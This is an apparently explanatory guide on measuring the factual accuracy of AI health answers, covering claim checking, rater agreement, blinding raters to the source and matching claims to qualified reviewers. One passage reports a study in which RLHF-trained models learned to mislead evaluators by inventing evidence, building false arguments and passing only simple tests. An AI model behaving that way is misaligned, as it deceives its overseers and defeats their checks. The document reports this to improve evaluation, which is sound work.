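Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to extract only verifiable claims. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to those from SAFE in 93% of 360 comparisons. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 checking the claims.

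### Relabelling 200 FActScore claims

In Min and colleagues' study, two raters labelled a tenth of the biographies and agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on which system wrote the biographies. About 70% of their disagreements were over debatable claims. For example, Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer calls him an inventor in its title, but he commercialized the metal detector rather than inventing it.

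A more recent test found much lower agreement. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two graduate students separately labeled 200 claims from the FActScore dataset and agreed on only 73.0%. If each claim has one correct label, one of the students was wrong on each of the 54 claims where they differed. Their average accuracy was therefore at most 86.5%, and lower if both mislabeled any of the claims they agreed on.

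Chen and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 nano, a small AI model, could replace human labellers. Its labels matched the students' labels 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, slightly more often than the students' labels matched each other. These figures include chance matches, and they don't show that the model or the students were right. It isn't clear why agreement was so much lower than in Min and colleagues' 2023 study, although the raters in that study were experienced fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour test.

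### Rating sentences or whole answers

Bologna and colleagues tested whether rating medical answers in smaller units improves human ratings. They took 100 patients' questions from an online health service and collected one answer to each from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Six physicians, in two groups of three, rated the answers both as wholes and sentence by sentence, in alternating blocks. For the sentence ratings, they saw the full answer with one sentence highlighted, and they rated up to six sentences per answer.

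The table shows their agreement, measured with a version of kappa. The ranges reflect two ways of handling the sentence ratings.

| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

Rating smaller units improved agreement on correctness but made agreement on relevance much worse. This makes sense, since a rater can check a fact in one sentence but often needs the whole answer to judge whether that sentence is relevant. The gain for correctness may be slightly overstated, because this version of kappa runs high when nearly every item gets the same label. The physicians also re-rated six answers at the end of the study, and their correctness ratings were less consistent with their earlier ones when they rated by sentence (86%) than when they rated whole answers (97%),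 though six answers are too few to settle the matter.

Rating an answer sentence by sentence took 460 seconds, compared with 239 for rating it as a whole. Rating only three of six sentences took about as long as rating the whole answer and did not reduce agreement, and the scores correlated strongly (above 0.8) with those based on all six. Rating three sentences is therefore good enough for comparing systems on correctness, but it is a poor way to look for rare, dangerous mistakes because it will miss half of them.

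Rating sentences instead of whole answers also changed the ranking. On whole answers, the physicians scored 0.78 for correctness, behind GPT-4 at 0.92 and Llama at 0.93. By sentence, the physicians came first with 0.99, followed by GPT-4 with 0.98 and Llama with 0.93. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers mistook length for quality, since the physicians wrote the shortest answers. Raters may also have marked the physicians down for leaving things out, which wouldn't show up as an error in any sentence.

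### What claim checking misses

An answer to the patient who asked about Accutane could leave out the risk of birth defects and still score 100%, as long as all its claims were true. VeriScore's target number of claims doesn't solve this, because other true claims about acne would count as much as the missing warning.

People find omissions hard to judge too, as the physicians' low agreement on communicating risks suggests. The physicians had to work out what an answer should have contained. Bologna and colleagues propose trying checklists of risks. The charity could ask a pharmacist to list the essential warnings for each question before anyone reads the answers.

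Counting every claim equally also gives minor details as much weight as the main point. In Niwa and colleagues' data, only 25% of claims answered the question directly, while 65% gave related information. An assistant could get the main point wrong, add nine correct background details and score 90%. Niwa and colleagues therefore had raters label each claim's importance. These labels help with errors in the main point, but an answer can still mislead by describing a drug's benefits at length and mentioning a deadly interaction only in its last line.

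Claims that are each true can be dangerous together. An assistant might say that adults can take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets up to four times a day and a hot lemon cold remedy every four to six hours. Each claim may match the instructions on a packet, but many of these remedies also contain paracetamol, so someone who followed both could take twice the safe daily amount. A rater who sees the claims separately has no reason to object to either.

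VeriScore excludes advice because it isn't a verifiable fact, so raters would never check "stop taking your tablets once you feel better". The rules in *Human-AI Complementarity* count a recommendation as accurate if it is reasonable and widely held. The charity should label recommendations the same way and have a pharmacist judge whether a patient could safely follow each complete answer.

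## Hiding which system wrote the answer

The health charity now has 200 claims, half from assistant A and half from assistant B. If its raters can see which assistant made each claim, their opinions of the two assistants may affect their labels. A rater who trusts A might accept its claim about a dose after a quick look, but spend twenty minutes trying to disprove the same claim from B. Evaluators guard against this by blinding, which means keeping raters from knowing the system condition (the model, model version or human author that produced the text).

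### How to blind the raters

The charity can first give each claim a random code. Someone who does no rating keeps the key that links the codes to the assistants. The charity then removes everything that identifies the source, including logos, file names, document properties, links to the original chat and any phrase in which an assistant names itself.

The charity should mix the two assistants' claims and give each rater a different random order. If raters labelled all of A's claims in the morning and all of B's in the afternoon, tiredness could look like a difference between the assistants. When raters compare two whole answers, each assistant should appear on the left half the time, chosen at random. Suppose raters pick the left-hand answer 54% of the time when the two are equally good. An assistant that always appeared on the left would then get 54% of the votes even if it was no better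 than the other. Randomising the sides cancels out this bias on average.

Bullet points, headings and emoji can also reveal which system wrote an answer. Evaluators can convert every answer to the same plain layout, unless they are testing layout. The charity has mostly done this already, because its claims are all short statements written in one style. But if raters also see the original answer, they see the assistant's style too. Showing them only the sentence or two they need reduces the problem.

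Raters should not see each other's labels, and the adjudicator who settles their disagreements should also be blinded to which system wrote each answer. If the charity's two raters disagree on 30 claims, the adjudicator decides 15% of the final labels, probably including many of the hardest ones. An adjudicator who knew the source could reintroduce the bias that blinding the raters was meant to prevent.

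Analysts can introduce bias too, for example by excluding a batch of doubtful labels after noticing that this helps system A. They can avoid this by seeing the systems only as X and Y until they have settled the exclusions and calculations. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, analysed their data without knowing which experimental condition was which. Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, gave the analysis to a blinded researcher who had not collected any data, because several authors worked for the study's sponsor.

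### How labels change people's ratings

Researchers can test whether a label affects ratings by changing the label and keeping the text the same. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) did this in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, where crowdworkers chose between a text by a person and a text by an AI model. Each pair consisted of a Wikipedia article's introduction and an AI rewrite of it, two summaries of the same news story, or two arguments for the same position. Some workers saw no labels, some saw correct "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" labels, and some saw those labels swapped. Each worker could take part under only one of these conditions per task, and the researchers collected 16,200 judgements in all.

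The table shows how often workers preferred the text that a person had really written.

| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten introductions | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Arguments | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Without labels, workers slightly preferred the AI texts. Swapping the correct labels shifted their preferences by 32 to 37 percentage points, although the words were identical.

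The study's design probably contributed to these large effects. Workers had to choose between two texts that people found about equally good, so even a mild dislike of AI could decide their choice. They also judged readability, clarity and persuasiveness, which leave more room for opinion than a fact-check does.

The effect was smaller when people rated medical advice on a scale. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments, with 1,050 and 1,230 people. Everyone read the same four exchanges, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted the replies and a physician had edited them, but the researchers told one group that a physician had written them, another that an AI had, and a third that a physician and an AI had worked together.

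In the first experiment, people who thought a physician had written the advice rated it as more reliable than those who thought an AI had. The difference was 0.28 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the "physician" group would give a higher rating than one from the "AI" group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. The gap for empathy was almost the same, at 0.27. Replies labelled as written by a physician working with an AI scored no better than those labelled as AI alone.

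The second experiment found the same pattern. People were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI was involved (d of at least 0.31). The experiment left out the 137 people who could not correctly name the source at the end. Excluding them makes sense for testing the effect of a label people have noticed, but it probably makes the effect look larger than it would be among everyone who saw a label.

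The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand in either experiment. Reis and colleagues take this to mean that people did not simply give advice labelled as AI lower ratings on everything. It also suggests that blinding matters more for some qualities than for others.

### The ethics columnist's lost advantage

Meincke and colleagues tested moral advice, using 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They had GPT-4 answer each dilemma too, giving it one example of Appiah's replies so that it could match his style. The researchers divided 642 members of the public into three groups and gave each person five dilemmas.

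One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or an AI. They chose the AI 27.4% of the time. The other two groups read both pieces of advice and chose the more useful one. The group that could see which advice was the AI's chose it 46.8% of the time, compared with 53.7% for the group that couldn't.

The same groups also rated each piece of advice from 1 to 7. When people could see the sources, they rated Appiah's advice 0.28 points higher than the AI's (d = 0.18). When they couldn't, they rated the AI's advice 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

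The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is hard to interpret because the group that saw no advice also answered a different question. But the two groups that read the advice answered the same question about the same texts, so the source labels explain the difference between them. That difference was modest, about 7 percentage points, but it changed which adviser came out ahead.

Other experiments had similar results. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content -- Until They Know It's AI*, Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) showed participants answers to popular questions and told half the participants who or what had written each answer. Participants tended to prefer the AI's answers overall, but much less so when they knew the source. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, which attributed advice to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT, found that the stated source accounted for about 3% of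 the variation in how credible people found the advice, after allowing for the other factors in the experiment.

Bias from labels matters more when evaluators are trying to measure a small difference. HealthDay's *Adults Prefer Messages Written by AI in Communication With Doctors* (2025) describes a survey of 1,455 people who rated replies to patients' messages. They were 0.30 points more satisfied with replies written by AI than with those written by people, and 0.13 points more satisfied when a reply was labelled as written by a human than when it was labelled as written by AI. If the two effects add up, accurate labels would have reduced the AI's lead by almost half.

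### When the label made no difference

Some groups of raters react differently. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomized study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated advice as highly as a human specialist's. They followed the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. Physicians can compare advice with what they already know, so they may rely less on the label than the public would. Attitudes to medical AI may also have changed since Reis and colleagues ran their experiments.

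Ben Shitrit and colleagues had five hospital physicians put 25 real clinical problems to three AI systems and rate the final answers, knowing which system they were using. The same physicians later rated AI answers to 25 new problems without knowing the source, mixed with answers that researchers had written by hand. Their median rating was 4 out of 5 both times. A null result like this is more informative if the study was large enough to detect a modest bias.

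But the researchers calculated, based on matched pairs, that the smallest difference they could reliably detect was about half a standard deviation, nearly twice the effect that Reis and colleagues found. The two stages also differed in more than the blinding. In the first, physicians questioned the systems themselves and could ask up to ten questions per problem, while in the second they read answers somebody else had obtained. The study could therefore have missed an effect of the label.

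Labels can even favour AI. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert*, people making judgements about sport at the 2024 Olympics felt slightly more confident after receiving information labelled as coming from an AI than from an expert. Evaluators therefore can't correct for bias by adding a few points to the AI's score unless they know which way their own raters lean, and by how much.

Most of this evidence concerns a choice between a person and an AI, while the charity is comparing two AI assistants. Raters may feel less strongly about two companies than about humans and machines, but someone who uses assistant A every day may well favour it. True-or-false labels are probably less affected by such preferences than ratings of usefulness, especially if raters have to copy out the passage that supports each label.

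### Evidence from clinical trials

Medical researchers have studied blinding for much longer. In a drug trial, an outcome assessor judges whether each patient has improved, much as a rater judges an AI answer. An assessor who knows that a patient received the new drug may see an improvement that isn't there.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues' 2012 review compared blinded and unblinded assessors in 21 clinical trials that used both to judge the same yes-or-no outcome. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36%. Most of these outcomes required some judgement, as many ratings of AI answers do.

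MetaBLIND, a larger 2020 study by Moustgaard and colleagues, casts doubt on the average size of the bias. It covered 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials on the same question. Within each meta-analysis, the researchers compared blinded trials with unblinded ones. They found no evidence of an average difference in the estimated benefit, including when they looked only at the blinding of outcome assessors.

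The two results can be reconciled. MetaBLIND compared different trials, which may have differed in their patients or in how carefully the researchers ran them, and its estimates were too imprecise to rule out some bias. Hróbjartsson and colleagues made the cleaner comparison, since blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome in the same trial. But researchers may pay for both kinds of assessor mainly when they expect a problem, so those 21 trials may show more bias than usual.

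Moustgaard and colleagues still advise researchers to use blinding, partly because their result might be wrong. The case for blinding is stronger for the charity because it is easier to do. A drug trial can require making a convincing dummy pill, but the charity can hide the source of 200 claims with a spreadsheet, perhaps in an afternoon.

### How raters might recognise a system

Removing a system's name may not be enough to hide which system wrote an answer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of how well AI models do professional work, such as writing reports and preparing slides and spreadsheets. Experts in each occupation saw a request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work. The published results cover 220 tasks. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts compared each attempt with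 a human professional's work, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time.

OpenAI removed model names from the files but left the style and content alone. Patwardhan and colleagues say experts may still have been able to identify the model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Since OpenAI was testing its own models against its competitors', a grader who favoured one company could have affected the result. OpenAI could easily have removed Grok's name from the answers, but a model's general writing style is harder to disguise.

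A computer can detect these habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five AI assistants had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and still did much better than chance after another AI model had rewritten the texts.

That doesn't show that the charity's raters could do the same. The classifier learned from thousands of texts labelled with the correct answer, while raters usually see far fewer, aren't told whether their guesses are right, and are busy checking facts. Zhu and colleagues' crowdworkers picked out the human text 50% of the time for both the rewritten introductions and the arguments, which is no better than chance, and 57% of the time for the summaries. With 1,800 guesses per task, 57% is too far above half to be luck, although the researchers conclude that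 workers couldn't tell the texts apart.

Some people are much better at recognizing AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five people who often used AI for writing to judge whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 articles. Their majority verdict was wrong on only one article. Telling one AI from another may be harder, but removing the systems' names may not be enough to blind raters who use AI heavily. The charity could ask raters beforehand which assistants they use.

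### The Swedish clinicians

*Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how hard it is to interpret raters' guesses. The researchers took 26 readers' letters about relationships and mental health from the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, along with the published replies by psychologists, psychotherapists or psychiatrists. They gave 20 of the letters and their replies to a chatbot based on GPT-4 as reference material, and it answered the other six letters in the style of a professional columnist. The researchers removed bullet points and other obvious signs of AI from its replies.

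Forty psychologists and three psychotherapists each read at least two randomly chosen letters, along with both replies to each letter. They rated every reply from 1 to 5 for scientific quality and for three kinds of empathy, and guessed whether an expert or an AI had written it. They also said which reply in each pair they preferred. The researchers had hoped for 64 participants but ran short of time and money. They collected ratings of 208 replies, in 104 pairs.

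The clinicians guessed the author correctly 45% of the time, about what they would get by chance. The AI's replies scored higher than the experts' on two of the three kinds of empathy. The differences in the third kind and in scientific quality were too small to be conclusive.

The results look very different when the replies are grouped by who the clinicians *thought* had written them.

| Quality | Really by AI | Really by an expert | Believed to be by AI | Believed to be by an expert |
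|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | 3.46 | 3.21 | 2.93 | 3.75 |
| Emotional empathy | 3.45 | 3.05 | 2.42 | 4.12 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.67 | 3.39 | 2.91 | 4.19 |
| Motivational empathy | 3.66 | 3.27 | 2.83 | 4.13 |

In 93.55% of cases, clinicians preferred the reply they believed an expert had written. Franke Föyen and colleagues conclude that clinicians are biased in favour of experts.

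Clinicians who prefer the replies they believe an expert wrote may be biased, but unbiased clinicians could produce the same numbers. A psychologist might read two replies and prefer the warm, sensible one to the bland one. When the questionnaire then asks who wrote each, she might guess that a professional wrote the one she preferred because it was better. If every clinician did this, they would prefer the "expert" reply 100% of the time, even though their beliefs about the author had never affected a rating.

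This explanation also fits the low accuracy. A clinician who always assumes the expert wrote the better reply will be wrong whenever the AI wrote it. The clinicians rated the AI's replies somewhat higher overall, so we'd expect them to be wrong slightly more than half the time, and they were.

*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) describes an experiment by Porter and Machery in which readers were more likely to believe that a person had written a poem if ChatGPT had written it. The readers liked ChatGPT's poems more, partly because they were easier to understand, and took their own enjoyment as a sign of a human author.

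The size of the gap also suggests that much of it comes from clinicians inferring the author from the reply's quality. Replies that clinicians believed were by an expert scored 1.7 points higher for emotional empathy, about 1.9 standard deviations. Reis and colleagues' randomly assigned labels changed empathy ratings by less than 0.3. This comparison is rough because the studies used different raters and texts, but it would be surprising if suspecting who wrote a reply affected ratings much more than being told.

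Assigning the author label at random solves the problem because the quality of the text can't affect which label it gets. Franke Föyen and colleagues could have told half the clinicians, chosen at random, that a given reply was by an expert and the other half that it was by an AI.

Even if the clinicians favored replies they thought an expert had written, the comparison between the AI and the experts may still be fair. Their guesses about who wrote each reply were about as accurate as chance, so they would have favored the AI's replies about as often as the experts'. That would add noise to the ratings without giving either side much of an advantage.

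### Testing the blinding with Bang's index

Evaluators can ask raters to guess the source of each item, with "don't know" as an option, and summarize the guesses using a formula from clinical trials called Bang's index:

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all responses in one condition

Suppose one of the charity's raters guesses the source of A's 100 claims, getting 50 right and 20 wrong and answering "don't know" for the other 30. The index is (50 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.30. It would be 1 if the rater guessed all 100 right, 0 if right and wrong guesses were equal in number, and −1 if the rater guessed all 100 wrong.

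An index of 0.30 could mean that the rater recognised 30 of the claims and guessed blindly at another 40, getting half of those right. It could equally mean that she had a faint hunch about all 70 claims for which she named an assistant.

The sample also limits how precise the index can be. If r and w are the shares of right and wrong guesses and n is the number of responses, its standard error is

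√[(r + w − (r − w)²) ÷ n]

Here the standard error is √[(0.5 + 0.2 − 0.09) ÷ 100], or about 0.08, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.45. So the rater probably did better than chance, but it isn't clear by how much. The formula also assumes the guesses are independent, which is doubtful when they all come from one person, who may have a single theory about how A writes.

The charity has to calculate the index separately for A and B. The table shows why, using two possible sets of guesses about B's 100 claims.

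| What the rater does | Index for A | Guesses about B's claims | Index for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can often tell the assistants apart | 0.30 | 50 right, 20 wrong, 30 don't know | 0.30 |
| Usually guesses A, whatever the source | 0.30 | 20 right, 50 wrong, 30 don't know | −0.30 |

In the second row, the rater cannot tell the assistants apart but says "A" more often than "B". Anyone who looked only at A's claims would wrongly conclude that the blinding had failed.

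Bang's index has the same weakness as the Swedish guesses, because raters may infer the source from the quality of the answer. Suppose assistants A and B each make 100 claims, of which 90 of A's and 80 of B's are true. A rater who has heard that A is better guesses "A" for every true claim and "B" for every false one. She identifies the source of 90 of A's claims correctly and 10 incorrectly, for an index of 0.80. For B, she gets 20 right and 80 wrong, for an index of −0.60, even though she hasn't recognised either assistant's style. Partly because of this problem, the 2010 edition of CONSORT, the standard guidelines for reporting clinical trials, dropped the request for researchers to report whether their blinding had worked.

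Blinding can fail even when the index is zero. Half the raters might recognise A while the other half consistently mistake it for B. A cautious rater might answer "don't know" despite a correct suspicion that affects her labels. A high index doesn't show that the labels are biased, since a person can recognise an assistant and still judge its claims fairly.

The index is still useful as a warning. If it is high for both assistants, the charity should look for whatever gives them away, perhaps by asking raters to explain a few of their guesses. It should ask for guesses only after the raters have finished labelling, so that they don't start looking for clues while they work.

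For a more direct test, the charity could recruit extra raters and show them a sample of the claims with assistant names attached at random. If the same claim gets more "false" labels under B's name than under A's, the names are affecting the raters' judgement. The charity would have to tell these raters afterwards that some of the names were wrong, and keep their labels out of the main results.

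### When style is part of the answer

Some researchers go further and disguise the style of the answers. Ben Shitrit and colleagues gave all the answers in their blinded stage a similar layout, length and style of language. The objection is that style is part of what users receive. A patient may find a dose easier to follow in a short list than in the middle of a paragraph, so turning every answer into plain paragraphs would remove a real advantage.

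GDPval shows how much presentation can matter. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was particularly strong on document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when the researchers told it to check its work more carefully, including how its pages looked. Stripping out the formatting to hide the models' identities would have removed some of the quality that the experts were there to judge.

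Editing can also mean that a study no longer tests the system as people normally use it. The Swedish clinicians rated GPT-4's replies without their bullet points, and participants in the study by Meincke and colleagues read advice that GPT-4 had written after seeing an example of Appiah's work. Both choices make the comparison of the advice itself fairer. But somebody who types the same problem into a chatbot may get a reply that looks quite different, and may like it more or less.

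If raters are judging correctness, the charity can remove nearly all the style, as long as somebody checks that the edited claim still means the same thing. If they are judging helpfulness, they should see the answer as a patient would, with the names removed, even though some may recognise the assistant.

If the charity can afford it, one group could rate the original answers and another could rate plain versions. If A beats B only in the original format, either patients would benefit from A's presentation or raters recognised A and favoured it. Randomly assigned names would help distinguish these explanations.

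Patients will know which assistant they are using. If the charity wants to predict whether they will follow the advice, it should show raters the assistant's name, because trust in the source is part of what it is measuring. To decide which assistant makes fewer false statements, it should hide the name.

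## Choosing reviewers who can judge specialised claims

Hiding an assistant's name stops raters from favouring it, but they still have to work out whether its claims are true. Anyone who can read a patient leaflet could check some of the charity's 200 claims. Others need a pharmacist, and a few may need one who works with a particular kind of medicine.

### What expertise adds

Experts know which sources to trust. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions for testing AI models, included one about how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after being opened in a sterile environment. The official answer was one hour. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, checked the question with an independent expert in 2025. They concluded that the one-hour limit in the US standard covers vials but not ampoules, which staff should use immediately after opening.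 Slides on the California pharmacy regulator's website can give the mistaken impression that the limit covers ampoules too. A careful non-specialist could therefore check an official-looking source and still mark the wrong answer correct.

Experts also notice what an answer leaves out. Ibuprofen can raise lithium to toxic levels in the blood, so a pharmacist would expect any advice on painkillers for someone taking lithium to warn of this. A rater who doesn't know about the interaction has no reason to check for the warning.

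Judging how much an error matters takes expertise too. People who take methotrexate for arthritis usually take it once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. If an assistant wrote "daily", a pharmacist would want to report the error straight away, whereas a wrong year for the drug's approval could wait.

### Credentials, subfield and skill at rating

Reviewers' qualifications are easy to check, but they may be in the wrong subject. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had a PhD in the relevant field, or were working towards one, answered 65% correctly, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Highly skilled people from other fields answered only 34% correctly, although they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour on each question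 on average. Random guessing would give 25%.

GPQA's question writers wanted questions that people couldn't answer by searching, so the gap between experts and non-experts would be smaller for most claims about medicines. But the results show that time and a search engine can't always replace knowledge of the subject.

Some claims need a reviewer whose field matches more closely than others do. Most pharmacists can probably check claims about common painkillers, but a claim about chemotherapy doses may need someone who works in cancer care. OpenAI found only a weak effect from matching physicians' specialties to the questions in HealthBench, its 2025 test of health answers.

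Knowing a subject well doesn't guarantee skill at rating answers about it. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper by the makers of Humanity's Last Exam, reports that some outside reviewers misunderstood the benchmark's multiple-choice questions. These reviewers may have known the subject well, but they looked for sources to support an open-ended answer instead of picking the most plausible option.

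Raters seem to become more accurate with practice. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Google DeepMind researchers had online workers check sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot. Raters working without AI help were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later one, when the pool had more practice. Some of the gain may have come from less accurate raters dropping out.

Careful generalists can also do well on some tasks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared subject experts, crowdworkers and the paper's authors, who were attentive but not specialists in every subject. On texts where AI models mostly agreed on the label, the experts agreed with one another 93% of the time, the authors about as often, and the crowdworkers much less. The task was sorting texts by written definitions, which is different from checking medical facts, and people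 can agree and still be wrong. Even so, a charity that can't afford a pharmacist for every claim has good reason to look for careful generalists.

### How non-experts miss errors

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) recruited 300 members of the public for three experiments. Participants read answers to patients' questions from HealthTap, a telemedicine site. Doctors wrote some of the answers, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote the others. Four physicians had already sorted the AI's answers into high and low accuracy.

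In the second experiment, 96 people who passed the screening each judged ten answers without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows the share of answers they considered valid and their average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, for trust and how likely they would be to follow the advice.

| Answer | Valid | Trust | Would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
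| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

People rated the AI's low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and the differences could be due to chance. They also found the AI's answers easier to understand, which may have made those answers seem more reliable.

The 87% isn't the share of dangerous falsehoods that people accepted, because Shekar and colleagues classed an answer as low accuracy even if three physicians said "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate and the fourth said "yes". Participants were also imagining themselves as patients, and nobody asked them to look anything up. The experiment is a fair guide to how raters judge an answer only by reading it, but it probably exaggerates how often someone who could check a patient leaflet would be fooled.

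Raters can also get worse at spotting errors as developers train a model to win approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Evaluators, many of them teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read.

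Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved more of their wrong answers. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on people's general preferences between chatbots, evaluators approved 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7% before training. When they trained it on judgements of answers to this kind of question, the share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Evaluators judging the second model were wrong 58.5% of the time overall, which is worse than random guessing. The trained models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence and to build consistent but false arguments.

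The researchers ran a similar experiment in which ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to check each program. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, although they knew how to program and could run the code. In a pilot, evaluators had tended to check a program with two or three simple tests. The trained model wrote more programs that passed such tests but failed harder ones.

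The experiment's design partly caused that second result, because Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how people judged programs. The models were also small, and the time limits were severe. But many rating projects put raters under time pressure, and developers train chatbots on people's approval. The charity shouldn't assume that raters who caught most of last year's errors will catch those of a new version. It could test them on some claims from the new version that a pharmacist has already checked.

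### The Gemini contractors

Raters need a way to say when they can't judge a claim. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had taken this option away from some of the people who rated Gemini's answers. They worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, and scored answers on truthfulness and other criteria, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*.

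The old guidelines told raters to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or maths. The new ones, as Android Authority describes, told them not to skip prompts that required specialised knowledge, but to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked expertise in the area. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* says they could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required special consent forms. One contractor objected that skipping had allowed tasks to go to someone better qualified.

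Google replied that its raters do many kinds of work and give feedback on more than an answer's content. It also said that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms.

Google's point about the range of the work is reasonable, since someone who knows no cardiology can still tell whether an answer about heart drugs is readable. The notes could also have been useful if Google set aside the accuracy scores that came with them. But if it averaged those scores with everyone else's, guesses would have counted as much as informed judgements. That matters even if Google uses the ratings only to evaluate Gemini, not to train it, because a developer who relies on a misleading measurement may release a worse product.

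### Sending each claim to the right rater

The charity can send each claim to the least specialised rater who can check it. The table gives three examples.

| Claim | First rater | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug. | Trained non-specialist | An official leaflet settles it. |
| Ibuprofen is a safe choice for back pain if you take lisinopril for blood pressure. | Pharmacist | The risk depends on the patient's kidneys and other medicines. |
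| Omeprazole makes the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel less effective. | Specialist in heart medicines | Official warnings and a clinical trial point in different directions. |

The procedure could work as follows:

1. A pharmacist sorts the claims by what it would take to check them, without seeing which assistant made them.
2. Each rater either labels a claim and copies out the supporting passage, or declines and explains why.
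3. Declined claims go to a more specialised rater.
4. If nobody available can check a claim, the charity records it as unresolved and notes what kind of specialist it would need.

The pharmacist has to sort both assistants' claims by the same rule. If more of A's difficult claims went to non-specialists, they might miss more of A's errors, and A would look more accurate than it was.

Declining to judge a claim shouldn't count against a rater. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, raters could choose "Can't confidently assess", but the instructions discouraged it and the researchers scored it as a wrong answer. That scoring is reasonable for measuring how much a group of raters gets right, but using it to decide whom to rehire would encourage raters to guess.

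Sending experts only the claims that need them saves money. Suppose pharmacists charge $130 an hour, the rate Cecil and Freedman paid their medical experts, and take five minutes per claim. Having two pharmacists label each of the 200 claims would cost about $4,330. If non-specialists could label 140 of the claims at $2.50 per label, the price in Niwa and colleagues' project, the total would fall to about $2,000. Because experts' time is scarce, *Thomson* (2026), a report on training AI models, recommends checking draft guidelines against a checklist before any expert starts work.

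The procedure's main weakness is that raters don't always know when they lack the expertise to judge a claim, so they won't always decline it. In Shekar and colleagues' first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were correct about half the time. They rated their confidence at about 3.9 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were also more likely to approve wrong answers with high confidence after the models' training.

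A pharmacist should therefore relabel a random sample of the claims that non-specialists handled. Relabelling 28 of the 140 claims would cost about $300. If seven of the 140 labels were wrong, the sample would have about an 80% chance of including at least one.

AI models may also help find difficult claims. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, experts' agreement fell from 93% to 60% on texts where AI models disagreed with one another. The charity could have several models label every claim and send those they label differently to a pharmacist. This would miss any false claim that all the models label as true, so it can't replace the random sample.

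### Expert errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Experts also make mistakes, even in their own fields. GPQA's experts got about a third of the questions wrong, and hundreds of qualified people failed to catch errors in Humanity's Last Exam.

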